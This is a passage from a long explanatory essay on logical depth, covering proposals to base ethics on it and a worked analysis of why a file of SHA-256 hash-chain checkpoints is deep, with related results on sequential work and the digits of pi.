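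Distance from equilibrium is not enough to preserve depth. The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably erases details such as the positions of old sunspots fairly quickly. The solid Earth contains many more records of its past, and Bennett thinks it could continue gaining depth as long as an outside source of energy keeps it out of equilibrium. He also suspects that little depth is ever destroyed, because deep objects tend to leave traces in their surroundings.

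### Starting a computation and storing its result

A program that would take a long time to run can still be shallow. Bennett calls an object ambitious if a universal computer given it as input runs for a very long time and then halts. The 1,000-bit shortest program for x is ambitious, since it runs for 10¹² steps. But it is incompressible and therefore shallow, and nothing in it shows that anyone has run it. An agent could spend less than a second writing a program that would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps to run, but the program would add almost no depth unless a computer ran it and stored a suitable result.

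A weather forecast illustrates the difference between an ambitious object and a deep one. Moser (2009), in *A General Notion of Useful Information*, observes that a ten-day forecast contains no more information than the equations behind it, but saves its owner from running the simulation again. The equations and starting data resemble an ambitious object, and the forecast can be deep, provided no shortcut produces it faster.

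Two infinite sequences show the same contrast in an extreme form. One is the halting sequence, which goes through all programs in a fixed order and has a 1 for each program that eventually halts and a 0 for each that does not. *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, explains that the first n bits of this sequence contain very little information. For example, the first million bits can be computed from the number of the first million programs that halt, which takes only about 20 bits to write down. A computer can run all million programs side by side until that many have halted, and the rest never will. But no computable function bounds how long this takes.

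Chaitin's Omega is the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses halts. Its first n binary digits are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To use them, a computer runs all programs side by side and adds 2⁻ᴸ to a running total whenever a program of L bits halts. Once the total reaches the number given by those n digits, no more programs of up to n bits can halt, because one more would push the total above Omega. So n digits of Omega are enough to compute about 2ⁿ bits of the halting sequence.

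Omega is shallow because it is incompressible, while Bennett proved that the halting sequence is deep. *Relativized depth* (2021) defines an infinite sequence as deep if, for every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints the first n bits within the limit is longer than the shortest program with no time limit, by more and more bits as n increases.

A version of the slow growth law holds here too, under which no computation that keeps to a computable time limit can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a short proof that uses probabilities instead of program lengths. A sequence is shallow if some computable assignment of probabilities is within a constant factor of algorithmic probability on infinitely many of its initial segments. A time-limited computation carries such an assignment over to its outputs, so a shallow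 input gives a shallow output.

No computable time limit is long enough to recover the halting sequence from Omega, although Omega contains all the information required. Bennett calls the halting sequence "wise" because many other deep objects are quick to compute from it. A computer can also use Omega to determine which programs halt, but only by running them again.

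## The proposal that depth makes things valuable

A stored result saves its owner a computation, and if the last copy disappears, someone has to do the computation again. Bennett (2013) based an ethical proposal on this need to repeat lost work in *Computation and Civilization*, a talk to users of high-performance computers. He wanted a standard of value that did not put humans at the center, because people who try to base ethics on reason tend to distrust any standard that favors one group. He also hoped that mathematics could help with disputes such as security versus privacy, where gaining one good means giving up another and neither side can persuade the other.

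Bennett first considered counting natural things as good and artificial things as bad. He dropped the idea because humans and everything they make are products of nature. He then proposed that whatever is complex, or hard to replace, is valuable, and that complexity should be measured by logical depth. On this view, a good deed increases the complexity of the universe by building something that would be hard to replace.

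By this standard, literature, genomes, ecosystems and cultures have value, and so do thoughts and emotions, which Bennett regards as purely physical arrangements of matter in the brain. The worst losses are of things that exist nowhere else, such as a good book that survives in a single copy or a species with one member left. Copying prevents many such losses. Bennett thinks that some copies of Shakespeare's works, the human genome and the Model T Ford would probably survive even a major asteroid impact.

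Information can be lost permanently if nothing makes a durable copy of it. Bennett gives the example of raindrop marks in a dry riverbed, which the next rain washes away. Light reflected from the marks carries the information into space, where nobody on Earth can catch up with it. He roughly estimates that the Earth radiates away many millions of times more information than its rocks capture. He suggests writing a chosen record in a durable digital medium and burying many copies in stable rock so that it lasts until the Sun becomes a red giant.

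### Replacing a gas, a condor and a cow

Something can be hard to replace without being deep. If nobody has a copy of a particular run of a million coin tosses, no computation can recover it, yet the run is shallow. The deep string x from the earlier example is easier to replace in one respect, since anyone who has its 1,000-bit program can recover it exactly by running the program for long enough. Depth measures only the computation a replacement would take for someone who already has the accidental details.

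Nick Szabo had explained in the 1990s why those details often don't matter. The process that makes a hot gas doesn't favor any particular arrangement of molecules, so Szabo regards it as trivial to make another gas of the same kind. A condor is much harder to make, because most combinations of genes produce nothing that can live, and even fewer produce something that can fly. It took evolution a vast number of failed birds to arrive at the condor. Szabo wrote that depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does because it distinguishes the condor from the gas.

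Depth alone doesn't depend on how many copies exist. Szabo considers a cow as deep as a condor, or perhaps a little deeper if breeders do better than natural selection. But one cow among a billion has far fewer deep bits of its own, because the other cows carry nearly the same DNA. Bennett accounts for copies in his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Symposium on Evidence in the Natural Sciences* (2014), where he calls an object valuable if it contains evidence, unavailable elsewhere, of a history that a computer would need a long time to recapitulate.

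With this condition, the value of an object is roughly how much the depth of the world would fall without it. Each of two identical books has a value close to zero, because the other would remain. Losing both would remove everything the text contributed, so the values of the two books do not add up to the value of the pair.

### Nuclear weapons, crowds and trees

Bennett himself pointed out that a nuclear weapon is a problem for the proposal, because it is complex but not good. He answered that one should average over the consequences. Hiroshima lost much complexity in a few seconds, including private thoughts, social relationships and some artifacts that nobody could reconstruct, even in principle, from the rubble and the survivors' memories. The slow growth law rules out creating depth at that speed, but does not limit how fast depth can be destroyed. Any death causes a similar loss on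 a smaller scale, though friends' memories and the results of what the person did usually preserve some of the complexity.

If we average over consequences, whether making an object was good depends on the expected depth of everything that follows, rather than on the object's own depth. But this answer gives the survivors' pain no weight of its own, because burns and radiation sickness count against the bomb only to the extent that they destroyed complexity.

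Bennett also worried that the happiness of many people might be like many copies of a good book, which are scarcely more valuable than one. He answered that people's experiences barely overlap. Adolescents in love often think that nobody has ever felt this way before, which amuses their elders, but Bennett suspected that the thought is true of other kinds of experience. He found that his own friends complicated his life in ways that overlapped only slightly. He also quoted a passage from the Jerusalem Talmud that compares destroying one life to destroying an entire world.

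For the joint depth of many lives to grow with their number on Bennett's measure, whatever is unique to each person would have to be deep. A lack of overlap is not enough, since two records of coin tosses don't overlap either, and they are shallow. Even if what is unique to each person is deep, the joint depth might grow with the number of lives only on a serial reference computer, not on a parallel one.

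An audience member asked why the argument should not apply to trees. By that reasoning, if each tree is unique, a beaver that kills many of them does a lot of evil, even if the forest has plenty of the same species left. Bennett called this a good question and extended it to bacteria. He guessed that the individuality of experience fades somewhere between humans and bacteria, so that killing an individual no longer resembles destroying a universe. But experience is not part of the definition of depth. An answer based on depth alone would be that two trees of the same species may differ mostly by accident, such as in where their branches grew, and that these accidents add little depth.

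On his closing slide, Bennett describes an ethics based on mathematics as possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people in practice.

### A standard for any agent

The philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye developed the idea further in *Universal Ethics* (2019). They want a standard that any agent capable of valuing things could use, including an organization, a robot, a piece of software or an extraterrestrial. It should apply to every physical object and to simulated and mathematical worlds. They note that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not universal in this sense. An ethics concerned only with humans could not settle whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life.

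They considered basing the standard on energy instead. But a measure of energy flow would make a painting worthless, because no energy flows through it, and an aluminum ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but is not particularly complex. They also considered information in the sense of meaningful data. They found this too hard to define, and it requires someone for whom the data have meaning, whereas logical depth depends only on the string.

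Vidal and Delahaye use Bennett's first definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, but their argument would work equally well with his final one. They use the term "organized complexity" for what depth measures, and propose three imperatives: to preserve it, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it.

The duty to preserve rests on the time and effort that organized complexity took to appear. Vidal and Delahaye see it in survival instincts, museums, heritage lists and computer backups. It covers things with no present use, because some of them become useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did when physicists needed it for the theory of relativity. The duty is weaker where many copies exist, and people may delete data that are easy to reconstruct. Nineteenth-century mathematicians published large tables of prime numbers, which fast algorithms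 have since made unnecessary. The tables' logical depth has not changed, since it does not depend on known algorithms or machine speed, but the tables are now much easier to replace.

Vidal and Delahaye conclude from the slow growth law that the duty to augment requires new work to build on earlier work. They list five ways to add up depth across separate things but don't choose one.

The recursive imperative covers indirect help. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates organized complexity, and writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to be lost. Founding a library protects the book, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries protects the library. Vidal and Delahaye mention that a library's security system has little complexity of its own but is valuable because of what it guards. They extend this reasoning to the Earth's climate and energy supplies.

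They then suggest that the rise of organized complexity could replace human happiness as the utility function in a utilitarian framework. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with one tries to bring about the outcome with the highest number. Depth then becomes the quantity to maximize, and the three imperatives no longer apply independently. An agent that maximized only total depth would preserve an old object if that increased the total, and destroy it if its materials could yield more depth in another form.

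### Species, art and killing

Vidal and Delahaye show that their standard agrees with many values people already hold. On their account, killing a human is bad because each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, and surely has very high depth, even if nobody can measure it. Hurting someone is bad because it damages that deep structure. The same reasoning applies to harming animals and other living things.

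Proponents argue that an animal from an endangered species deserves more care than one from a species with millions of members, because extinction would make the species' organized complexity impossible to recover. They compare this to the story of Noah's ark, in which a single pair of each species is enough. But whether a species can be recovered depends on more than its depth. Many details of a genome are frozen accidents, which no amount of computation could restore after an extinction. If evolution later produced a different species of equal depth, total depth would be as high as before, and the proposal would give no reason to miss the original.

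Vidal and Delahaye value art because an artist has worked out a rich and original structure. A minimalist painting may have little structure in itself, so they locate its depth partly in the new relations it creates with the world. They value scientific theories for the effort that went into them. In their view, happiness is valuable only because it supports organized complexity. Pleasure and pain evolved because they helped organisms survive and reproduce, and happy people tend to build up their abilities and relationships.

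The standard fits less well with human equality. Vidal and Delahaye admit that applying it strictly would, at first sight, value a genius above an average person. They still recommend equal rights, as the solution most compatible with democracy and therefore with the efficiency of society as a whole. This makes equality depend on its effects. They judge political systems the same way. They believe democracies are better than totalitarian societies at preserving and creating complexity, but write that if the reverse turned out to be true, people should prefer totalitarian societies.

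### Depth as a measure of cost

Szabo's remark about value came with a warning that applies to the later proposals. He thought deep objects tend to be valuable because they tend to be reusable. A part designed for one purpose, for example, is likely to serve another. But he saw many exceptions. The last California condor would cost far more to replace than the billionth cow, yet the cow is more useful to anyone who wants a meal or a jacket. He concluded that depth objectively measures cost, and that calling something valuable just because it is expensive resembles Marx's labor theory of value.

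Vidal and Delahaye write that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild, which is the step Szabo warned against. Marx's theory similarly bases a commodity's value on the labor that producing it requires, excluding hours that a competent worker would not have needed. Logical depth likewise excludes steps that an equally simple but faster program could avoid. But Marx added that labor on a useless product creates no value, and the definition of depth has no such restriction.

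### Whether an uncomputable standard can guide anyone

In a 2018 preprint on human and AI ethics, *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, Zenil accepts that depth is a sounder basis for ethics than entropy. He objects that nobody can compute depth, so it gives little guidance and may lead to inaction. Trying to increase depth is a reason to fund science or build a museum, which both have a good chance of increasing it. The goal offers little help to someone who wonders whether to give money to charity or torture an animal, and killing a neighbor might raise depth or lower it. Zenil also complains that a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample by claiming that nobody can foresee all the ways depth might increase. He compares this to religious arguments that appeal to a hidden plan.

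Vidal and Delahaye had already addressed computability in the preprint that Zenil cites. They concede that people could rarely prove the exact depth of a string and would have to approximate it. But Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable too, and people approximate it for practical purposes such as filtering spam. They hope that similar tools will work for depth. One early attempt they cite is a 2012 paper on classifying images, which Zenil wrote with Delahaye and Cédric Gaucherel.

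Depth is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity. Any program that prints a string sets an upper limit on the string's complexity, and a shorter program always gives a better limit. The natural estimate of depth is the running time of the shortest program anyone has found. This estimate can be too low, because a slightly shorter program may run for far longer, or too high, because another program of the same length may be far faster. An agent that maximized a practical estimate would score well with strings whose fast programs nobody had discovered yet.

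But most of Zenil's examples would remain difficult even if depth were easy to compute. Someone who could calculate the depth of any string would still have to predict the effects of a gift to charity. Vidal and Delahaye reply that every theory that judges actions by their consequences, including one based on maximizing happiness, needs good models of the world.

That is a fair answer about charity, but it works less well for torture. A theory based on happiness counts the animal's pain as bad apart from its later effects. On Vidal and Delahaye's account, an injury is bad because it damages structure. Pain need not damage structure, and a scar or a bad memory also adds evidence of a past event.

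Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, also wants to value complex systems but rejects depth as the way to identify them. He objects that there is no practical way to find the shortest program, and that a microprocessor or a symphony counts as deep only if one includes the history of its makers. Every artifact might then turn out more complex than the people who made it. Vidal and Delahaye recognize a related difficulty, since a person's history could start at birth, at the origin of life or at the beginning of the universe. They leave the starting point open.

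In principle, Bennett's definition determines where an object's history starts, because it counts the history in the object's most concise description. If the shortest program for a chip's design had to simulate the evolution of its designers, the chip would be about as deep as they are, just as a small fossil can be as deep as the organism that left it. This looks strange as a ranking of value. Bennett's condition that the evidence be unavailable elsewhere reduces the problem, since most of the history behind the chip also left evidence in billions of living people.

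### The objections that the proponents anticipate

Vidal and Delahaye answer several other objections in advance.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| The standard ignores intentions. | Whether an act was bad and who is responsible for it are separate questions. |
| It is too abstract to apply. | A theory based on happiness also has to choose between totals, averages and the worst off. |
| People often prefer simple things. | Following one's values takes effort. Someone who enjoys airport novels might still save the last copy of a Nobel laureate's novel instead. |
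| Minimalist art can be expensive. | Prices depend on rarity and on buyers' tastes, and they differ from ethical value in every theory. |
| A murderer is complex too. | The murderer has destroyed complexity and may destroy more, so a solution has to protect society as well as the murderer. |

None of their objections concerns a long computation with a meaningless result, and Bennett does not consider one in his talk either. Zenil raised the problem, using cryptocurrency mining as his example, while Vidal and Delahaye praise Bitcoin's blockchain as deep.

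Vidal and Delahaye come closest to the problem when they discuss science. They tie a theory's importance to the effort behind it, then add that they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". Logical depth can't distinguish that kind of effort from any other, because it counts the steps of a computation whatever their purpose. They could require the result to mean something to someone, but they chose logical depth so that their standard would not have to refer to anyone's understanding.

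## How a hash chain produces a deep and meaningless string

A hash chain starts with a string x₀ and repeatedly applies a hash function H, so that xᵢ₊₁ = H(xᵢ). We will use SHA-256, a standard hash function whose outputs, called digests, are 256 bits long, and let x₀ be 256 zeros. The digests look like random bits and contain no message. If nobody can compute a late digest without computing the earlier ones, a file of these digests is evidence only of a long computation.

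A program that runs the chain for T steps needs the code of the hash function, the number T and a loop. The internal constants of SHA-256 come from the roots of small primes, so the program can compute them instead of listing them. We assume that the program takes 5,000 bits on a simple machine. It stays about that long however large T is, provided T has a short description, as 10¹⁵ does.

### The last digest is shallow

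The last digest of a hash chain is not deep, however long the chain is. The digest has 256 bits, so a literal program for it needs fewer than 400 bits, including the copying instruction and an end marker. A program that short cannot be compressed by 400 bits, so the digest is shallow at any significance level of 400 or more. It is almost certainly shallow at somewhat lower levels too, because the 5,000-bit chain program is longer than the literal program and very few 256-bit strings have any program much shorter than themselves.

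The answer changes for a computer that already has SHA-256 built in. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett calls an object y deep relative to x if every program of nearly minimal size that computes y from x runs slowly. Given the code of SHA-256, an instruction to run the chain for 10¹⁵ steps might take 100 bits, about 150 fewer than the 256-bit digest. The last digest may therefore be deep relative to the hash function, but with only about 150 bits of significance.

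Making the output longer is not enough either. Suppose a program uses the last digest to seed a fast generator, which produces 32 megabytes of random-looking bits. Another program could contain the seed instead of computing it. This adds at most 256 bits and removes the entire chain, so the 32 megabytes would be shallow at a significance of 300 bits.

### A file of checkpoints

An output that is deep at high significance must contain many parts that each take a long time to compute. Running the chain for T steps and recording N checkpoints at regular intervals produces such an output. With T = 10¹⁵ and N = 10⁶, there is a checkpoint every billion steps, and the file has 256 million bits, or 32 megabytes. A processor that computes 10 million hashes a second would take about three years to produce it.

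A program for this file can save time by storing some of the checkpoints literally. Each one it stores costs 256 bits and saves the T/N steps that lead up to it. A program that stores k checkpoints is therefore about 5,000 + 256k bits long and runs for T − kT/N steps. It is also compressible by about 256k bits, because the 5,000-bit program can reproduce everything it stores. At significance s, only programs that store fewer than about s/256 checkpoints qualify, so if no better shortcut exists, the depth of the file is

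Dₛ ≈ T(1 − s/(256N)).

This formula is an original calculation, not a published theorem. It omits the few bits that specify which checkpoints the program stores, and it gives depth in calls to the hash function, each of which takes a few thousand elementary operations. The table gives the resulting depths for the 32-megabyte file. Its last column is for a reference computer with as many parallel processors as the program can use.

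| Significance s, in bits | Checkpoints the program can store | Depth on a serial computer, in calls | Depth on a parallel computer, in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | Almost 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | About 3,900 | 9.96 × 10¹⁴ | About 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 25,600,000 | About 100,000 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁹ |
| 128,000,000 | About 500,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| 253,440,000 | About 990,000 | 10¹³ | 10⁹ |

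On a serial computer, the depth falls in a straight line as more bits of unexplained assumptions are allowed. Someone who claimed that the file took half as long to make would need 128 million bits of them.

Depth falls much more on a parallel computer because stored checkpoints let many processors work at once. With three checkpoints spread evenly along the chain, four processors can each compute a quarter of it. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in checking a hash chain. Given a set of intermediate points, one processor per point can verify the chain in a fraction of the time, although the total work stays the same. So the file is very deep on either kind of computer at low significance, but on a parallel computer a few thousand bits of assumptions remove most of the depth.

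The number of checkpoints sets the highest significance at which the file can be deep, and the length of the chain sets the depth. Doubling the chain's length without adding checkpoints doubles the depth and leaves the file the same size. With fewer than about 20 checkpoints, the file would be shorter than the 5,000-bit program and therefore shallow. At the other extreme, storing all 10¹⁵ digests would take 32 petabytes. Writing them out would take as long as computing them, to within a modest factor, so that file would have little depth for its length.

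If the chain has no shortcut, the checkpoint file comes almost as close as any object could to the depth limit that the slow growth law sets for a process of T steps. On a serial computer, three years of hashing then produce about as much depth as three years of any other computation could.

### Why nobody can prove that the chain has no shortcut

All of this depends on the assumption that computing the chain takes about T calls. Nobody has proved this for SHA-256 or any other practical hash function, and a general proof would settle the P versus PSPACE problem.

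Suppose the digests have n bits and someone asks for a particular bit of the digest after T steps, where T can be as large as 2ⁿ. Running the chain answers the question with little memory, because the computer only has to store the current digest and a step counter. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. If P equals PSPACE, a computer can compute the chain's digest at step 2ⁿ in time polynomial in n, so every exponentially long hash chain has a shortcut. Proving that some hash chain has no such shortcut would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ.

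Most computer scientists expect P and PSPACE to differ, but that would not settle the question about hash chains. It would guarantee only that some problem in PSPACE is hard, and that problem might have nothing to do with hashing.

A proof that P equals PSPACE would not necessarily make the 32-megabyte file shallow either. "Polynomial" describes how running time grows with n, and the shortcut might still be slow when n is 256. For example, a method that took n⁷ steps would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps, more than the chain's 10¹⁵ calls.

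There are unconditional proofs that some computations cannot be sped up, but they concern specially constructed problems. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) reviews several of them. By the time hierarchy theorem, some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in about n². It follows that no single method can greatly speed up a universal machine on all programs, though a particular computation, such as a hash chain, could still have its own shortcut. By another theorem, a Turing machine can be redesigned to do the same work faster by any constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input, so constant-factor differences in depth mean little.

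Because the proof is missing, Bennett relies on cryptography. Cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions are fast functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. He notes that if they exist, a process can make deep objects in time polynomial in their depth and with very little memory, and that some physical processes would do so too.

### What holds if the hash function is random

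Cryptographers often analyze a hash function in the random-oracle model, which treats it as a truly random function that anyone can use only by submitting an input and receiving the output. Chung, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *On the Compressed-Oracle Technique, and Post-Quantum Security of Proofs of Sequential Work*, explain why chains are slow in this model. We can imagine that coin tosses settle each output the first time someone asks for it, so xᵢ₊₁ is not settled until someone submits xᵢ. Anyone who wants xᵢ₊₁ without submitting xᵢ can only guess it, with a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. Extra processors do not help, because nobody knows the next input until the previous call has returned.

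This argument became important in research on proofs of sequential work, which let someone show that they have spent a long time computing without making the verifier repeat the computation. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, in *Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work*, wanted such proofs for timestamping. An inventor could start a long computation from a document, and the result would show that the document had existed for at least as long as the computation takes.

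In Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan's method, the inventor labels each node of a large network with the hash of the labels of several earlier nodes. The inventor sends the verifier a short digest that commits to all the labels, and the verifier asks to see the labels of a few randomly chosen nodes and of the nodes that feed into them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 100 random checks will miss all of them only about once in 38,000 attempts. They chose a network that still contains a long path after any small fraction of its nodes is removed, so someone who passes the checks must have computed a long sequence of hashes along such a path.

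The security of the method depends on how quickly anyone can produce a long hash sequence. Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020), in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World*, give the known bound for ordinary computers in the random-oracle model and prove one for quantum computers. Their bounds cover any sequence in which each string contains the digest of the one before, including a plain hash chain. Quantum computers needed a separate proof because they can search faster. To find an input with a given n-bit digest, a quantum computer needs only about 2ⁿᐟ² hash calls, compared with about 2ⁿ for an ordinary computer.

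Suppose an attacker can make a million parallel calls per round and wants to produce a chain of 10¹⁵ digests in fewer than 10¹⁵ rounds. With 256-bit digests, the bounds on the attacker's chance of success are roughly as follows.

| Attacker | Source of the bound | Greatest chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Blocki and colleagues | About 1 in 10³⁵ |
| Quantum computer | Blocki and colleagues | About 1 in 7 billion |
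| Quantum computer | Chung and colleagues | About 1 in 10¹⁴, up to a constant factor |

The two quantum bounds apply to an attacker who has to present every digest in the sequence, but the checkpoint file leaves out nearly all of them. Blocki and colleagues also prove a much weaker bound for an attacker who has to produce only the last digest of a chain with a random starting point. For 256-bit digests, this bound gives no guarantee for chains longer than about eight million steps. That is a limit of the proof, since nobody has found an attack. Bennett defined logical depth using an ordinary computer, and in that setting the simple argument about unseen coin tosses covers the checkpoint file too.

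### Programs that nobody could find

These bounds apply to an attacker who receives a puzzle and then tries to solve it. But depth depends on every program that prints the file, including programs nobody would ever find. One of them might contain a few thousand bits that happen to let it skip most of the chain. A counting argument, also an original calculation, shows that this is extremely unlikely if H is random.

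Suppose someone writes a program before the coin tosses determine H. To save k billion calls, the program has to skip at least one call in each of at least k of the million segments between checkpoints. The answer to a skipped call is random, and it has to lead to the exact checkpoint the program prints. Since a segment has a billion calls, the chance of this is at most about 10⁹/2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻²²⁶. The chance for all k segments is at most about 2⁻²²⁶ᵏ.

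There are fewer than 2²²⁶ᵏ⁻¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 226k − 100 bits, so the chance that any of them succeeds is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A program that saves k billion calls therefore almost certainly needs at least about 226k bits. Storing k checkpoints takes 256k bits, so no other method can make the program much shorter.

Bennett's final definition also requires the fast programs to be compressible, and the same count shows that they are. Successful programs of any given length are so rare that giving one's position in a list of them takes about 226k fewer bits than writing it out, not counting some instructions for making the list. If H is random, the file's depth on a serial computer at a significance of 128 million bits is therefore almost certainly between 4.3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ calls.

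### Real hash functions

SHA-256 is not random, because a few thousand bits describe it completely. Cryptographers have constructed schemes that are secure in the random-oracle model and insecure with every real hash function, though Chung and colleagues say this does not seem to happen with natural schemes. Mahmoody and colleagues find it reasonable to conjecture that functions like SHA-256 are highly sequential, and Boneh and colleagues report that iterating SHA-256 is widely believed to be the fastest way to compute its iterates. They allow for small gains, since parallel circuits can speed up a single call.

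A similar belief about another group of functions turned out to be wrong. The developers of Ethereum, a blockchain network, wanted a verifiable delay function, one that takes a long time to compute even with many processors but has a unique output that anyone can check quickly. One candidate was MinRoot, which repeatedly takes a root of a number modulo a 256-bit prime. Its designers wanted to stop attackers from computing it more than twice as fast as the reference hardware. The Ethereum Foundation then invited experts to attack it for three days.

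Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues write in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the attack refuted the assumption that nobody can parallelize the individual rounds of MinRoot, and refuted the same assumption for two earlier functions, Sloth++ and VeeDo. The attack works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. An attacker can search for a way to write the number in terms of small primes and look up their roots in a table. With 2²⁵ (about 34 million) processors and a memory of size 2⁴⁰, this takes less time than computing the root on one processor. How much less depends on how quickly the processors can communicate.

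The attack speeds up each round, but the rounds still have to happen one after another. It also takes far more total work than the ordinary method, so it reduces depth by some constant factor on a parallel reference computer but not on a serial one. SHA-256's mixing has no known structure of this kind.

But the case does weaken the argument that SHA-256 can be trusted because cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades. Herold and colleagues point out that the tools from that research do not help in judging delay functions, because a function's delay is unrelated to how well it resists collisions (pairs of inputs with the same digest). They also note that few people have studied how much massive parallelism can speed up basic operations, because it wastes so much hardware. The evidence that long SHA-256 chains have no shortcut is therefore weaker than the function's reputation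 suggests. However, a constant-factor speedup would hardly matter for depth, and nobody has proposed a way to skip steps.

A verifiable delay function combines a slow computation, a unique output and a fast check. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, prove that nobody can build one from a random oracle alone. This does not rule out sequential hashing. A plain hash chain has no fast check, so the result does not provide a shortcut for computing it. Proofs of sequential work have a fast check, but their outputs are not unique.

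### When a chain starts to repeat

A chain of 256-bit digests must eventually repeat one, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ of them. After that, the chain repeats the same sequence, since each digest determines the next.

The first repeat comes much sooner than 2²⁵⁶ steps, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. After t steps there are about t²/2 pairs of digests, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. A repeat becomes likely when t is about 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸. A processor that computes 10 million hashes a second would take more than 10²⁴ years to compute that many. For a chain of 10¹⁵ steps, the chance of a repeat is about 4 in 10⁴⁸.

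The cycle limits depth. The digest after 10¹⁰⁰ steps already appears within a few times 10³⁸ steps. A program can find it by running the chain until it repeats, measuring the length of the cycle and working out where in the cycle step 10¹⁰⁰ falls. So a chain of 10¹⁰⁰ steps is no deeper than one of about 10³⁹ steps.

Adding a step counter to the input prevents this. The rule becomes xᵢ₊₁ = H(i, xᵢ). If the same digest appears at steps 5 and 900, the next digests will almost certainly be different because the counter values differ. The counter adds only a few dozen bits of memory for any chain a real computer could finish.

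Even with a counter, spacing checkpoints further apart adds depth only up to a limit. At every step, some of the possible values of xᵢ lead to the same next digest. If H is random, all 2²⁵⁶ possible values will have merged into one after about 2²⁵⁷ steps. A program could therefore compute a much later checkpoint by starting from an arbitrary value a little more than 2²⁵⁷ steps before it. Longer digests raise this limit, which is already far beyond what any computer could reach.

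### Computational irreducibility

The hash chain is an artificial example of what the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called computational irreducibility, which means that nobody can find a system's state after n steps without going through the steps. He conjectured that most systems that evolve by fixed rules have this property.

Wolfram's usual examples come from the 256 elementary cellular automata, which resemble Bennett's automaton except that each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Starting from one black cell, row n has up to 2n + 1 cells, so computing every row through row n takes about n² updates. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that some complicated-looking rules have a shortcut. For example, each row of rule 158 is a simple repeating pattern of black and white cells, so a program can write row n directly in about n steps.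 Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose pattern looks random, or for rule 110, which can carry out any computation.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining an automaton as irreducible if the logical depth of row n grows like n². They rejected this definition because a process can be irreducible even if its individual states are shallow. For example, a function whose value is always 0 or 1 may be very hard to compute for large n, but no single bit is deep. The last digest of a hash chain is shallow for the same reason.

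Their final definition concerns the whole sequence of states. Roughly, a process is irreducible if any program that computes the state after n steps, for every n, must produce data along the way from which each earlier state can be quickly recovered. They prove that no program can predict such a process faster than a simulation of it. Depth, by contrast, concerns a single string, and the best program for that string may work for no other. Depth also requires a record, so an irreducible process makes something deep only if enough of its slow-to-compute states survive. The checkpoints preserve those states.

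If Wolfram's conjecture is right, rule 30 can produce deep and meaningless strings without cryptography. A program of a few hundred bits generates row 500,000, which has about a million cells, in 2.5 × 10¹¹ updates. Storing an earlier row would save little time, because row m takes about 2m bits to store and saves only m² updates. Storing row 50,000, for example, would take 100,000 bits and save 1% of the work. However, a parallel computer could update all the cells in a row at once and finish in 500,000 steps, fewer than the number of cells in the row. The 32-megabyte checkpoint file would still take such a computer at least a billion hash calls, unless the significance level is high enough to allow storing nearly the whole file.

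## Long computations that are less deep than they look, and one that is deep

Someone can spend years on a computation and end up with a shallow string. A string's depth depends on the fastest program that produces it and contains little redundancy, and this program may be a shortcut that nobody ran or even knows. As far as anyone can tell, a file of hash-chain checkpoints has no shortcut. The digits of π have one, and so does a well-known cryptographic puzzle that took years to solve. Bitcoin's ledger seems to have none and is very deep, but writers on depth disagree about whether that makes it valuable.

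### The digits of π

Vidal and Delahaye give the first million digits of π, a piece of music and the string of prime numbers as examples of strings with a large logical depth. Bennett was more cautious in 1994, claiming only that the second million digits of π might be deep. He chose them because they look random and he knew of no small program that prints them quickly.

Whether the binary expansion of π is deep depends on how many steps a program needs for each digit. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, call it "not shallow" because any short program takes a non-negligible time to print many digits, but a program that prints only zeros also takes a non-negligible time to print many of them.

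A simple method for computing n digits of pi adds up a series of fractions. The number of terms is proportional to n, and each term requires an operation on an n-digit number, so the total is about n² steps. In 1976 Richard Brent and Eugene Salamin independently published a much faster method, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits in each round, so fewer than 20 rounds are enough for a million binary digits. Each round takes a few multiplications, divisions and square roots of n-digit numbers. The fastest known methods do each of these in about n log n steps, so the total is about n(log n)² steps. The figures below leave out constant factors.

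| Binary digits of π | Simple method, in steps | Fast method, in steps | Fast method, steps per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 4 × 10⁸ | 400 |
| 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹¹ | 900 |
| 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,600 |

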